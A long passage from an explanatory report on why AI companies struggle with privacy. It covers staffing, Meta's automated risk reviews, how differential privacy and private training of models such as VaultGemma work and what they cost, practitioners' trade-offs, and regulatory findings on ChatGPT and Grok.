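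According to Help Net Security's *Privacy teams feel the strain as AI, breaches, and budgets collide*, respondents whose boards backed privacy reported more consistent use of privacy by design, the practice of building protections into a product from the start. However, organisations that had suffered breaches reported about as much privacy by design as those that had not. Either the practice does little to prevent breaches, or respondents overstate their use of it too much for the survey to detect a difference.

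IDM reports that ISACA approached 47,600 people for the survey, all of whom held one of two ISACA certificates or had "privacy" or "data protection" in their job titles, and only about 4% responded. People under strain may have been more willing to take part. The sample can also change from year to year, and a larger share of small organisations would lower the median team size even if no team had lost anyone. ISACA sells training and certificates, and its summary recommends one of them next to the finding about missing technical skills. Team sizes may still have fallen, but the true fall could be considerably smaller than three people per team.

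Deng and colleagues' review gives some independent support. The studies they read consistently describe responsible AI teams as short of staff, particularly people who work on design, on policy or with users. Where such jobs exist, they are often insecure. Companies tend to assign engineers to building the main model, and the teams that own the model or product often set the timetable and budget for evaluating it. Leaders frequently resist practitioners' requests for more time when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

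Start-ups have the hardest time finding resources, according to the review, because survival comes first. Iwaya and colleagues' interviews suggest that people in small companies often have more influence over decisions. However, one of the designers in Yao and colleagues' study worked at a start-up-sized company where nobody was responsible for data privacy. People in small companies may therefore lack the time to look for problems they have the power to fix, whereas those who look for problems in large companies may be unable to get them fixed.

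The review also includes studies from 2024 and 2025 that report new dedicated roles, mandatory checklists, internal audits and oversight boards, yet practitioners still describe a large staffing gap between responsible AI and ordinary AI development. Companies seem to have found it easier to add procedures than to move people and money. Privacy may have done better or worse than the average topic in the review.

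### Meta's automated reviews

A company can also respond to the burden of review by automating it. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments for its products. Until then, human reviewers had carried out almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, and a product team could not release an update without their approval.

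Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases an AI system immediately lists the risks it has identified and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

Meta said it wanted to streamline decisions and would automate only low-risk ones, while human experts would still handle new and complex issues. It also said it audited the automated decisions. However, NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

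Critics objected that faster launches with less scrutiny would create more risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that their employer doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy or give them a reason to prioritise it. Krieger saw room for some automation but said that self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking.

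After this change, product teams can no longer assume that a separate group will review everything, which could make them take more ownership of privacy. But the same people who gain from a quick launch now describe the project to the system and confirm that they have fixed its problems. Even an honest team can fill in the form badly. If the makers of the meeting assistant wrote that summaries go to "meeting participants", nothing in that answer would prompt a question about people who were invited but didn't attend. A human reviewer might miss this too, but she could ask what the phrase meant.

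Automated review can put the same questions to every team, record every answer and free scarce specialists for harder cases. At a company that releases as many updates as Meta, human reviewers may well have spent much of their time on changes that posed no risk. The argument is therefore mostly about how the system classifies projects as low-risk, which outsiders cannot check.

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated checks had reduced the need for manual review. A 2019 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, still requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product and to document its decisions. According to NPR, Meta's Irish headquarters would keep oversight of products and user data in the European Union, so the change may affect European users less. Meta could test whether the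 automated reviews catch as much as the human ones did by giving a random sample of approved projects to human reviewers who don't know the automated result, and publishing how often the two disagree.

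## Privacy tools and techniques: widely known, little used

Practitioners who have spotted a privacy risk and persuaded their managers to let them work on it still need tools and guidance. They use the checklists, code scanners, examples of earlier designs and experts that their companies provide, but find them too general for AI. Researchers have developed privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), technical methods that limit what data or a model reveals about individuals. Practitioners have heard of many PETs but rarely use the advanced ones.

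### Everyday aids

In the 2024 interviews by Lee and colleagues, 16 of the 35 practitioners consulted internal design references or experts. A user researcher working on a chatbot looked up how other teams in the company had handled their terms of service. Five participants described developer tools or forms. One machine learning engineer's company scans code as engineers submit it and flags privacy violations. A researcher at another company answers pop-up questions about whether a piece of code touches user data.

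Unlike an annual course or an expert on call, the scanner and the pop-up reach the engineer while she is writing the code. But they check only for problems their makers anticipated. The engineer behind the meeting assistant can tick a box to confirm that her query touches user data, have permission to use that data, and still train a model that outputs a caller's phone number. Lee and colleagues found that none of the tools participants described dealt with risks specific to AI.

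One of the participants who asked for a checklist, a data scientist, wanted it to certify that a dataset contained no locations, email addresses or similar details. Such a checklist would work well for a table with a column for each type of detail, but less well for a transcript in which someone reveals a location by mentioning that her office is opposite the cathedral.

Other responsible AI tools have the same weakness. Deng and colleagues found in their review that companies increasingly adopt toolkits, guidelines and documentation templates, but that few fit a particular product, industry or development process.

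Everyday aids also do little for someone who can't see where the data goes. Four of Lee and colleagues' participants struggled to work out the later consequences of collecting a piece of data, because so many systems and models in their companies might use it. A researcher who worked on machine learning tools said any one person "probably doesn't know every single model that's happening". A product director said data only sometimes left the company's cloud account, which made it difficult to "tease out the true risk".

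Suppose one team stores the meeting assistant's transcripts, a second copies them to train a search feature, and a third sends samples to an outside firm for labelling. Each team's code could pass an automated scan. But when a caller asks the company to delete her data, the first team deletes its transcripts and believes the job is done, although the copies remain. An up-to-date record of which models and suppliers have received which data would help more than a better checklist. Someone would have to maintain it, though, and companies seldom reward that work.

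### Which techniques developers know

The European study by Klymenko and colleagues is the most detailed source on what AI developers think of PETs. The researchers showed 25 developers a list of 19 technical and organisational protective measures and invited comments. After the interview, the developers marked each measure as one they had never heard of, had heard of, had considered using or had used. The researchers report that awareness was generally high but that adoption was minimal beyond a few methods, such as anonymisation.

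Awareness may be lower than this suggests. The developers filled in the form after the researchers had described every measure to them. The researchers asked them to answer as they would have before the interview, but that is hard to do accurately. Klymenko and colleagues suggest that awareness has risen since a 2021 survey of machine learning practitioners, but the difference could also be because their own participants were very senior.

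The table shows seven of the measures, with the number of developers who made substantial comments on each.

| Measure | How it works | Developers who commented | Main views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Train on artificial records that resemble the real ones | 15 | Common and useful, but may leak traits of the original data |
| Data cleaning | Delete sensitive details before training | 11 | Essential, but hard to do thoroughly on free text |
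| Differential privacy | Add random noise to hide each person's contribution | 9 | The "gold standard", but hard to balance against accuracy |
| Federated learning | Train on separate devices or sites and share only model updates | 9 | Familiar, but few had practical experience |
| Homomorphic encryption | Calculate on data while it stays encrypted | 7 | Slow, expensive and of unclear use for AI |
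| Machine unlearning | Remove one person's influence from a trained model | 7 | Interesting, but complex and unreliable |
| Anonymisation and pseudonymisation | Remove identities or replace them with codes | 6 | Should be standard, but easy to do badly |

These figures count comments about each measure, not developers who use it. Developers could discuss whichever measures they knew best or thought most or least effective, so a measure could attract comments because they disliked it. Most comments on homomorphic encryption were negative. Only two developers commented on private inference, which protects what people type into a model, but both strongly approved of it.

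Seven developers named data cleaning and similar methods as the most effective protection. These methods need few resources, and anyone can check that a phone number has been removed. But after the energy supplier's team cleaned its records, the complaint from the village doctor's ex-wife remained. Some developers also said that cleaning can leave identifying details behind, especially in unstructured text.

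Synthetic data has a related weakness. The supplier could train the chatbot on thousands of customer complaints invented by a model. If that model had learned from the real complaints, one of the invented ones might be about a village doctor. One developer objected that synthetic data comes from the original data, "which doesn't really solve the privacy problem".

Practitioners were even less hopeful about unlearning. Two developers pointed out that a company needs it only once something has gone wrong, and one called it a "last resort".

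Klymenko and colleagues write that the supporters of differential privacy described implementing it for AI, but that few developers could name a case where a company currently uses an advanced technique. Both could be true if most of that experience came from research and prototypes. Eleven of the 25 wanted better tools and tests because they had few ways to detect privacy risks, implement protections or evaluate them, which limits how much knowing about the techniques helps.

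### Why surveys disagree about PETs

Estimates of PET use vary widely. According to the Lisbon Council's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies The Time is now* (2026), 92% of organisations in a 2025 survey by a European marketing federation used PETs to help comply with the GDPR. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, writes in *Tackling barriers to privacy-enhancing technologies adoption* that adoption "remains low" despite its guidance.

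Most of the difference comes from how privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) are defined. The marketing organisations mainly used anonymisation and pseudonymisation, which many of them would probably need for the GDPR anyway. Shafieinejad, He and Kacsmar (2025) point out in *Adopt a PET!* that researchers use the term for specific algorithms or systems, whereas companies often include general practices such as impact assessments and privacy policies. They surveyed 22 people in Canadian industry about techniques that researchers study but companies have not widely deployed, including differential privacy and federated learning. Respondents' difficulties included fitting PETs into existing systems and working out how these tools help to meet legal requirements.

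### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy is worth examining closely because both the protection it gives and the accuracy it loses can be measured. Suppose the energy supplier wants to tell a debt charity how many customers in each village are behind with their bills. If it shares exact figures, and one village's figure rises from 9 to 10 in the month that the doctor's ex-wife opens her account, a neighbour who volunteers at the charity can guess that she is behind with her bills.

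With differential privacy, the supplier adds random noise to each figure, so that the result would look much the same with or without any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced the idea in 2006. In the version that AI developers generally use, a randomised method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results:

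P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability of getting a result in S from one dataset. The right side limits how much higher this can be than the probability of getting such a result from the other dataset. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a tighter limit and stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with the woman's data as without it. If the neighbour already thought it 50% likely that she was behind with her bills, the published figure could raise this to 62% at most. At ε = 8 the guarantee hardly limits what the neighbour could learn, since the same calculation gives 99.97%. These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less.

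The second number, δ (delta), is an allowance for breaking the limit. It has to be tiny, because a method that picked one customer at random from a million and published her whole record would satisfy the definition with a δ of one in a million.

A simple count needs no δ. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and is equally likely to raise or lower the figure. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε, which is 2 when ε is 0.5. The likelihood of a noisy result then falls by a factor of e^0.5 for each unit of distance from the true count. Since one person's data can move the true count by only one unit, it can change the likelihood of any result by at most a factor of e^0.5, as the definition requires.

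The standard deviation of Laplace noise is the scale multiplied by the square root of 2, or about 2.8 here. It is the same for groups of any size, so the relative error is larger for smaller groups.

| True count | Typical error | Range that contains the released figure 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 4 to 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.28% | 994 to 1,006 |

The charity could plan its services for a town with 1,000 customers in debt, but would learn little about a village with ten. No method could give the charity a precise figure for the village without revealing something about the people in it.

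Each further release weakens the protection. If the supplier publishes a new noisy figure every month for a year, the ε values add up to 6, and the charity could average the figures to remove much of the noise. The supplier therefore has to set a total limit, called a privacy budget, and decide what to do when it reaches that limit.

It also has to decide what counts as one person's data. In *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025) explain that the protected unit may be a person, a household or a single event. If the supplier protects each message separately at ε = 0.5, a customer who wrote in 12 times has a combined ε of 6. Two companies could therefore advertise the same ε and give their customers very different protection.

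Practitioners deploying differential privacy have few precedents to guide their choices. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a review that found at least 42 reported deployments in almost two decades, by organisations such as the US Census Bureau, Google and Apple. The researchers built a prototype public register of 21 deployments and tested it with 16 practitioners in the field. When asked to plan a new deployment, the participants based their choices on similar past deployments, but they judged similarity in different ways. They welcomed the register but worried about the effort and risk of making a company's choices public.

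### Training a language model with noise

Protecting a model's training data is much harder than protecting a count, because a language model has a billion or more parameters and any of them could carry traces of the data.

In ordinary training, a computer works through the data in batches. For each example, it calculates a gradient, meaning how each parameter should change to fit that example better. It then adjusts the parameters by the batch's average gradient. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so affect the model more than others. Private training usually uses DP-SGD, which adds two steps. The computer shortens any gradient longer than a fixed cap, to limit each example's influence, and adds random noise to the total before averaging. Developers then calculate ε and δ for the whole training run.

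In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters trained from the start with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the training, which guarantees an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words).

Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences. The batches had to be this large because of the added noise, which in the published settings had a standard deviation on each parameter of 0.614 times the cap on the length of a single sequence's gradient. Across a billion parameters, this adds up to a random push about 19,400 times as long as the cap. The combined gradient of 518,000 sequences can exceed that, since each can contribute up to the cap, but the combined gradient of 1,000 sequences could not. Training took 2,048 of Google's specialised chips and, on the published figures,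 about four passes through 13 trillion tokens, a dataset Google had used for a model with 27 billion parameters.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain what the guarantee means in practice in a shorter announcement also titled *VaultGemma*. The model essentially cannot supply a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but it can probably supply one that appears in many. This is sensible for general knowledge, but a person's phone number may also appear on many web pages. Some documents entered the training data up to seven times, and seven copies of a sequence would have a combined ε of up to 14. The δ is also less strict than it looks, because it is close to one divided by the number of training sequences (roughly 12.7 billion), and privacy researchers usually prefer it to be well below that.

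The protection still appears to work. Google's researchers took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorisation in VaultGemma, but some in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

The cost in quality was large. These are the percentages of correct answers on four standard tests.

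| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be due to Gemma 3's newer design rather than to private training. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares VaultGemma with a Gemma 2 model that trained on the same mixture of data, though it is twice the size. The models wrote encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, and another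 model checked each claim. About 50% of the Gemma 2 model's claims were correct, against about 40% of VaultGemma's. GPT-2, which had not trained on the original articles, scored about 39%.

### Private fine-tuning

Few companies train a language model from scratch. The energy supplier would fine-tune an existing model on its records, so it needs to know how much the noise reduces the benefit of fine-tuning.

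*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning sharply reduced the accuracy of small models. A one-billion-parameter version of Llama sorted news articles by topic with 90% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning and 77% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 80% to 48%, where guessing would score about 33%. Strengthening the privacy guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 3 lowered accuracy by only about two more percentage points on each task, so most of the loss came with the switch to private training.

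Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen before.

| Version of the model | Correct claims, articles on AI | Correct claims, articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

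Private fine-tuning lost most of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning, although the difference between their scores looks small. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score by 4.8 percentage points on the AI articles and 4 on the science articles. At ε = 16, private fine-tuning kept less than a fifth of the gain on the AI articles and less than two fifths of the gain on the science articles. At ε = 8, the model scored slightly lower on the AI articles than before fine-tuning, though the drop could be chance.

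The automated judgements often disagreed with those of the five graduate students who rated a sample of claims, but the students also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles.

Private training protects people by making a model less likely to repeat rare facts, but Ramesh and colleagues found that the model tends to make up something false instead of leaving those facts out. The energy supplier's chatbot might be much less likely to repeat the ex-wife's complaint, but it might also invent the terms of a tariff that only a few customers had asked about. Perplexity, a standard quality measure based on how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the problem. The private models often scored better on it while getting more facts wrong.

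### Why companies rarely use advanced techniques

Loss of accuracy is a good reason not to train a customer-service chatbot with differential privacy today, at least if the chatbot has to learn new facts. But it doesn't explain why companies don't use the technique for reports on large groups, where an error of 0.28% would rarely matter. Other techniques reduce speed rather than accuracy. Developers told Klymenko and colleagues that homomorphic encryption is slow, and one thought secure hardware for processing sensitive data was impractical at scale.

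*Between Promise and Practice* (Lohmöller, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) in business, not only in AI, and counts how many mention each obstacle to adoption.

| Obstacle | Studies that mentioned it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Lack of training and education | 14 |
| Choosing privacy parameters, such as ε | 12 |
| Trade-off between privacy and usefulness | 11 |
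| Cost of adoption | 11 |
| Changes to established ways of working | 11 |
| Lack of guidance about regulation | 8 |
| Demands on computing power | 4 |
| Lack of incentives | 3 |

The counts show how widely researchers have reported an obstacle, not how serious it is. Fifteen of the studies dealt with differential privacy, so choosing parameters looks like a more common obstacle than it would be for PETs in general. Incentives probably matter more than their three mentions suggest, because studies of people who work with PETs tend to miss companies that never considered using them.

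Even so, missing skills are a convincing explanation. Lohmöller and colleagues found that experienced practitioners also misunderstand what PETs do and set them up wrongly, which can remove the protection while everyone still trusts it. Differential privacy demands a lot of expertise, even from rich institutions. According to *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (2025), the US Census Bureau needed a large team of experts and more than five years to apply it to the seven-question 2020 census.

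Better software could remove part of this obstacle. Horstmann and colleagues found that developers already rely on existing code for privacy. Google has released the tools it used for VaultGemma as an open-source library, JAX-Privacy, and Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* presents it as suitable for fine-tuning language models. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a complete process for fine-tuning on a company's own data, including tests for memorisation before and after. This is close to what the 11 European developers asked for. A library can add the noise correctly, but the supplier still has to choose ε and decide whether to protect each message or each customer.

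It is often unclear what a PET would protect against. Differential privacy adds noise in training to limit what a model can reveal about the people in its training data. It doesn't protect the colleague whose chemotherapy appears in a meeting summary, because the assistant takes that information from the call itself. It also doesn't make secondary use acceptable to customers who never agreed to it. A team that rejects differential privacy for reasons like these may be right. Five of the European developers similarly found it hard to say which attacker federated learning was meant to stop.

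The ICO has called on organisations to use PETs, but *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* reports that the regulator has also been cautious about relying on differential privacy for compliance. The EDPB doesn't treat differential privacy as proof that a model is anonymous. A company that spends months on private training therefore can't be sure of any legal advantage over one that only removes names.

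Weak demand may be the hardest obstacle to overcome, because better software wouldn't change it. *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms* (2026), a study of real privacy incidents, found that existing measures could have helped in most of them. Many of the systems made money from personal data. The researchers argue that companies could often have redesigned them to share only group statistics, or to aim advertising at groups rather than individuals. A privacy engineer told Klymenko and colleagues that companies would have no other choice "if the customer is going to pay only for a privacy-friendly product". At present, few customers could tell whether a chatbot's makers had trained it with privacy protections, but they would soon notice if it gave worse answers.

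## How privacy is traded against other goals and what reaches users

Practitioners who know about a risk and have the authority and tools to address it must still decide whether protecting privacy is worth the trade-offs. In Lee and colleagues' 2024 interviews, practitioners described such trade-offs more than any other obstacle, including career incentives and lack of power. One lead designer said her team had "bigger fish to fry" than privacy.

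### Trade-offs over a product's life

Nine of the 35 participants put a feature's functionality and the user's experience first. A software engineer working on search said the team would not consider privacy "until we know our users have a positive experience". But a team usually has to run an AI feature on real data to find out whether people like it. The makers of the meeting assistant would have to record customers' calls and send out summaries to learn whether anyone finds them useful. By the time they turned to privacy, they would already hold the recordings, and their first customers would expect the product to keep working the same way.

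Seven participants described conflicts between privacy and business aims. A user researcher who worked on advertising said that without tracking people's behaviour, "there's no way that we could provide insights for advertisers". A team can shorten storage periods or improve the consent screen for such a product, but it can't remove the tracking without losing the insights advertisers pay for.

Another seven mentioned model performance. Three said that privacy rules left them with coarser data, and four said they had less data. One software engineer felt that higher privacy standards gave the team "less and less idea" of what a user is like. A machine learning engineer said that using less data or removing details "might degrade the model performance". Neither gave a figure for the loss, which varies a great deal between protections. Training with differential privacy can reduce performance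 considerably, as VaultGemma's test scores showed, but deleting phone numbers from call transcripts probably makes little difference to a model that writes summaries. A team that assumes a loss without measuring it may reject a protection that barely affects performance.

The most common complaint, from 19 participants, was extra engineering work. One software engineer said that the straightforward approach was often to use data another system already held, but that privacy requirements forced the team to take a longer one. Privacy also took time. Seven participants mentioned the effort of checking that a product met its requirements, two had waited for a privacy team to let them use training data, and three had waited for approval of a product proposal.

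### Why the costs look larger than the benefits

Lee and colleagues observe that the drawbacks of privacy work are easier to make tangible than its benefits. Suppose the makers of the meeting assistant consider excluding calls made by their customers' personnel departments from the training data. An engineer estimates that this would take two weeks. The team trains the model with and without those calls, and customers rate the summaries 4.2 out of 5 with them and 4.1 without. The team can put a number on both drawbacks. The benefit is that some employees' disciplinary hearings will not turn up in strangers' summaries, but nobody can say how many, or whether anyone would have noticed.

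Product testing can widen the difference. Companies often give two versions of a product to different groups of users and compare the groups' behaviour over a few weeks. A test like this can easily detect a slightly worse summary, but will almost certainly miss a leak that affects one caller in 100,000.

An architect of human resources software told Saha and colleagues that business clients also resist privacy requirements that would reduce what the software can do. He said compliance saves them from lawsuits, but "it doesn't make them money", which made it hard to put a price on.

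AI makes the problem worse because models often improve with more data. An ordinary booking app gains little from collecting more than a person's name and appointment time, but a team training a model can nearly always argue that more data might help. Lee and colleagues add that a loss in model performance can measurably worsen the user's experience, which gives opponents of a privacy measure a number to cite.

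*Why AI Practitioners Struggle with Privacy* suggests adding games to mandatory training to make the benefits of privacy less abstract. In one such game, *Hacked Time*, players move between the past and the present to see how earlier actions led to good or bad security. The interviews did not test this idea on practitioners. A game might help an engineer imagine the harm, but her manager would still see two weeks and a lower rating on the slide. Counting how many stored transcripts mention an illness or a dismissal would probably be more persuasive, because the manager could weigh that number against the two weeks and the rating.

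### What happened to the products

Trade-offs don't always go against privacy. A researcher working on a health and well-being product, which recorded page views, keyboard use and mouse movements, said that for research purposes, "the more data, the merrier". When the team turned the research into a product, it collected less data than the model could have used, out of respect for what people would be willing to share. The team that had planned to use data without users' consent gave up the plan. A developer told Saha and colleagues that his company's lawyers sometimes advised strongly against an outside tool that the developers had seen no problem with, and that the team then looked for an alternative.

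Other participants described what they gave up to protect privacy. The product director of a job-matching tool told Lee and colleagues that the company had an "aggressive" policy of deleting the data of customers who had not used the tool for a while, so the team lost the historical data it used as a baseline. Without that data, such a team may be unable to tell whether a new matching method works better than last year's.

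The team could delete the individual records but keep monthly totals, such as the number of matches and the share that led to a job. This would preserve most of the baseline with little loss of privacy. But the totals would help only with questions that someone thought of before the deletion. If the team later wanted to know whether the old method had worked worse for older applicants, it would be too late to find out. The team would still face a trade-off, but a much smaller one than choosing between keeping everything and losing everything.

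### Reusing an approved product

Some teams avoid the trade-off by informally deciding that their work raises no privacy issues. Five participants described such assessments to Lee and colleagues. One researcher, who built tools for tuning models, saw no privacy concern because the data was often a synthetic mathematical test function. The researcher was probably right if that description of the data was accurate.

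The data scientist whose team seldom discussed privacy had a weaker argument, which was that the team's recommender system derived from earlier work. They said that a different kind of AI feature brought every discussion back, "because now you're moving into new territory". The team was therefore treating new technology as the sign that privacy needed attention, but an old model can create a new risk if a company uses it for something else.

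Suppose a supermarket trains a recommender on loyalty-card purchases. The model represents each customer as a list of numbers, and customers who buy similar things get similar lists. A privacy review approves it for suggesting groceries in the supermarket's app. A year later, an insurer offers to pay the supermarket to send discounts to customers who are likely to be healthy. An engineer writes a short program that uses the existing lists to rank customers by how closely their shopping resembles that of people who buy diabetic products. Because she doesn't change the original model or collect new data, the team calls the feature derivative.

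| Question | Suggesting groceries | Choosing who gets the insurance discount |
|---|---|---|
| What data does the model use? | Loyalty-card purchases | The same |
| Where does the company store it? | On its own servers | The same |
| Which employees can open it? | The recommendation team | The same |
| What does the company do with the result? | Orders the products on a screen | Decides who receives a cheaper policy |
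| What happens if the model is wrong? | Someone sees a biscuit she doesn't want | Someone pays more because she shops for a diabetic father |

A review that covered only the first three questions would approve the new feature immediately. But customers agreed to grocery suggestions, so using their data for this feature is secondary use, and the supermarket is now also guessing at their health. The insurer can also infer that anyone who arrives with a discount code has passed the supermarket's test.

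Repeating a full review for every small change, such as moving the grocery suggestions to a different part of the screen, would be wasteful. A better test for skipping the full review is whether the purpose, the people affected or the recipients have changed. A team can check this in a few minutes without knowing how the model works.

### What developers produce when someone checks the code

The accounts so far come from practitioners describing their own work. Horstmann and colleagues examined the work itself in their experiment with the doctor's appointment app, which did not use AI. Each of the 30 developers had three privacy tasks, so there were 90 possible solutions.

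Only 11 of the 90 solutions fully complied with the GDPR. The other 79 include six that partly complied and some that the developers didn't finish. At least 19 of the 30 developers produced no fully compliant solution, and at most three fully complied in all three tasks.

Saha and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that most professional developers produced non-compliant solutions even when their task was privacy-sensitive. This is fair, although the researchers never mentioned privacy to a third of the developers. The other 20 had explicit instructions to comply, but 50 of their 60 solutions still did not.

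The task of letting doctors search past treatments is the most informative, because lack of awareness can't explain the result. Of the 30 developers, 28 recognised the privacy problem, but only six fully solved it. Horstmann and colleagues found that the developers put functionality first. Lee's participants said something similar about their companies, but these developers had no manager to overrule them and no promotion at stake. Putting functionality first may therefore be partly a professional habit, which a company could not remove just by changing its incentives.

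The experiment measured what a developer writes alone. In a company, a colleague, tester or privacy reviewer might catch mistakes before release, so the failure rate in finished products is probably lower. But AI products are probably no easier to get right, because removing someone's data from a trained model is harder than removing it from a backup.

Researchers have also used automated tools to compare released websites, mobile apps and browser extensions with their privacy policies. Saha and colleagues summarise these comparisons, which trace many mismatches to third-party components, especially for advertising and analytics. A ready-made component may save a developer weeks of work but collect data that the policy doesn't mention. The comparisons don't rely on people's accounts of their own work, and they support the idea that saving engineering time can affect what reaches users. However,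 they don't show whether the developer knew what the component collected.

### Three public failures

In the summer of 2025, people who shared a ChatGPT conversation through a link could tick a box to let search engines list it. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the magazine Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 conversations in Google's results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google*, the conversations did not explicitly identify anyone, but some reportedly contained details that could.

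Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI at first considered the feature's label "sufficiently clear". On 31 July its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option and working to get the conversations out of search engines. In his full statement, which Search Engine Land reproduced, Stuckey called the feature a short-lived experiment to help people discover useful conversations, and said it gave them too many opportunities to share things by accident.

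Users had opted in, so a review that asked whether the product obtained consent would have correctly found that it did. But some users misunderstood what they had ticked, which Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, treats as a design problem in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (2025). The number of conversations doesn't show how common the misunderstanding was, since some people presumably wanted theirs to be public. Stuckey explained what was wrong with the feature and what OpenAI had hoped to gain from it, but not who had approved it or whether anyone had objected, so the cause inside the company is unknown.

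Canadian regulators found a more serious failure in the original development of ChatGPT. In a joint report published on 6 May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta concluded that it did not comply with federal and provincial privacy laws (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report*, 2026). They considered the collection of training data overly broad (Insurance Institute, *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT probe finds*, 2026). According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the data included health conditions, political views and information about children.

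AI Law Wiki quotes Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, as saying that OpenAI launched ChatGPT "without having fully addressed known privacy issues". If people at OpenAI knew about the issues, lack of awareness was not the company's main problem, and more training would have done little. But Dufresne's phrase could also mean that specialists in general knew about them. The regulators set out to examine whether OpenAI's collection, use and disclosure of personal information complied with the law (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002*, 2026), which is a separate question from why the company released the product when it did.

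The dates also help to explain why immediate losses tend to outweigh privacy concerns. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the investigation began in 2023 after a complaint, and the findings came about three and a half years after the release. They focused on ChatGPT's early models, which OpenAI had long since replaced. The Alberta regulator notes that the company has begun to take steps to improve privacy. A manager deciding in 2022 whether to delay a launch by a month would have weighed a certain loss against criticism that did not come until 2026.

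The third case concerns Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 Dufresne began investigating sexualised deepfakes that people had made with Grok and shared on the social network X. *Privacy commissioner to release results of Grok deepfake investigation* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that the investigation would consider whether the companies had obtained "valid consent" to use people's personal information in this way. On 11 June Dufresne concluded that the deepfakes had violated Canadian privacy law, according to *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

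The people shown in the images may never have used Grok, so a team that judged the product by its users' experience could have left them out. A finding about consent shows that the product wronged them, but not whether the developers overlooked the risk, raised it and lost the argument, or accepted it.

### How strongly the barriers are linked to harm

There is fairly good evidence that barriers affect practitioners' decisions, but only weak evidence that they explain particular harms. None of these studies or investigations traced a product from a barrier inside a company, to the decision it influenced, to a person the product harmed.

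Researchers have studied separate parts of that path. The interviews connect obstacles to decisions, such as skipping a privacy discussion, but only through participants' own accounts. The experiment suggests that access to an expert improves the code, but the groups were small and nobody used the app. The three public cases connect products to real people but show little of what happened before release. The interviews can't be matched with the cases either, because Lee and colleagues could not reveal which organisations and products their participants described.

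A company may also release a harmful product without facing any of the barriers. Its staff may understand the risk and know how to reduce it, but its leaders may decide that an early launch is worth more than the likely penalty. From outside, this company looks the same as one that never noticed the problem. Guidance and better tools would help a company that missed the problem, but one that knowingly released the product would probably respond only to larger or faster penalties.

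Public failures also give a one-sided picture. Other companies may have the same tight deadlines and generic training without causing a scandal, and features that teams abandon over privacy rarely make the news. The property-company developer who had to send privacy questions back up himself told Saha and colleagues that without his warning about one change, "we probably would have just gone online with it". If he is right, one employee prevented a failure, and regulators and journalists had nothing to record.

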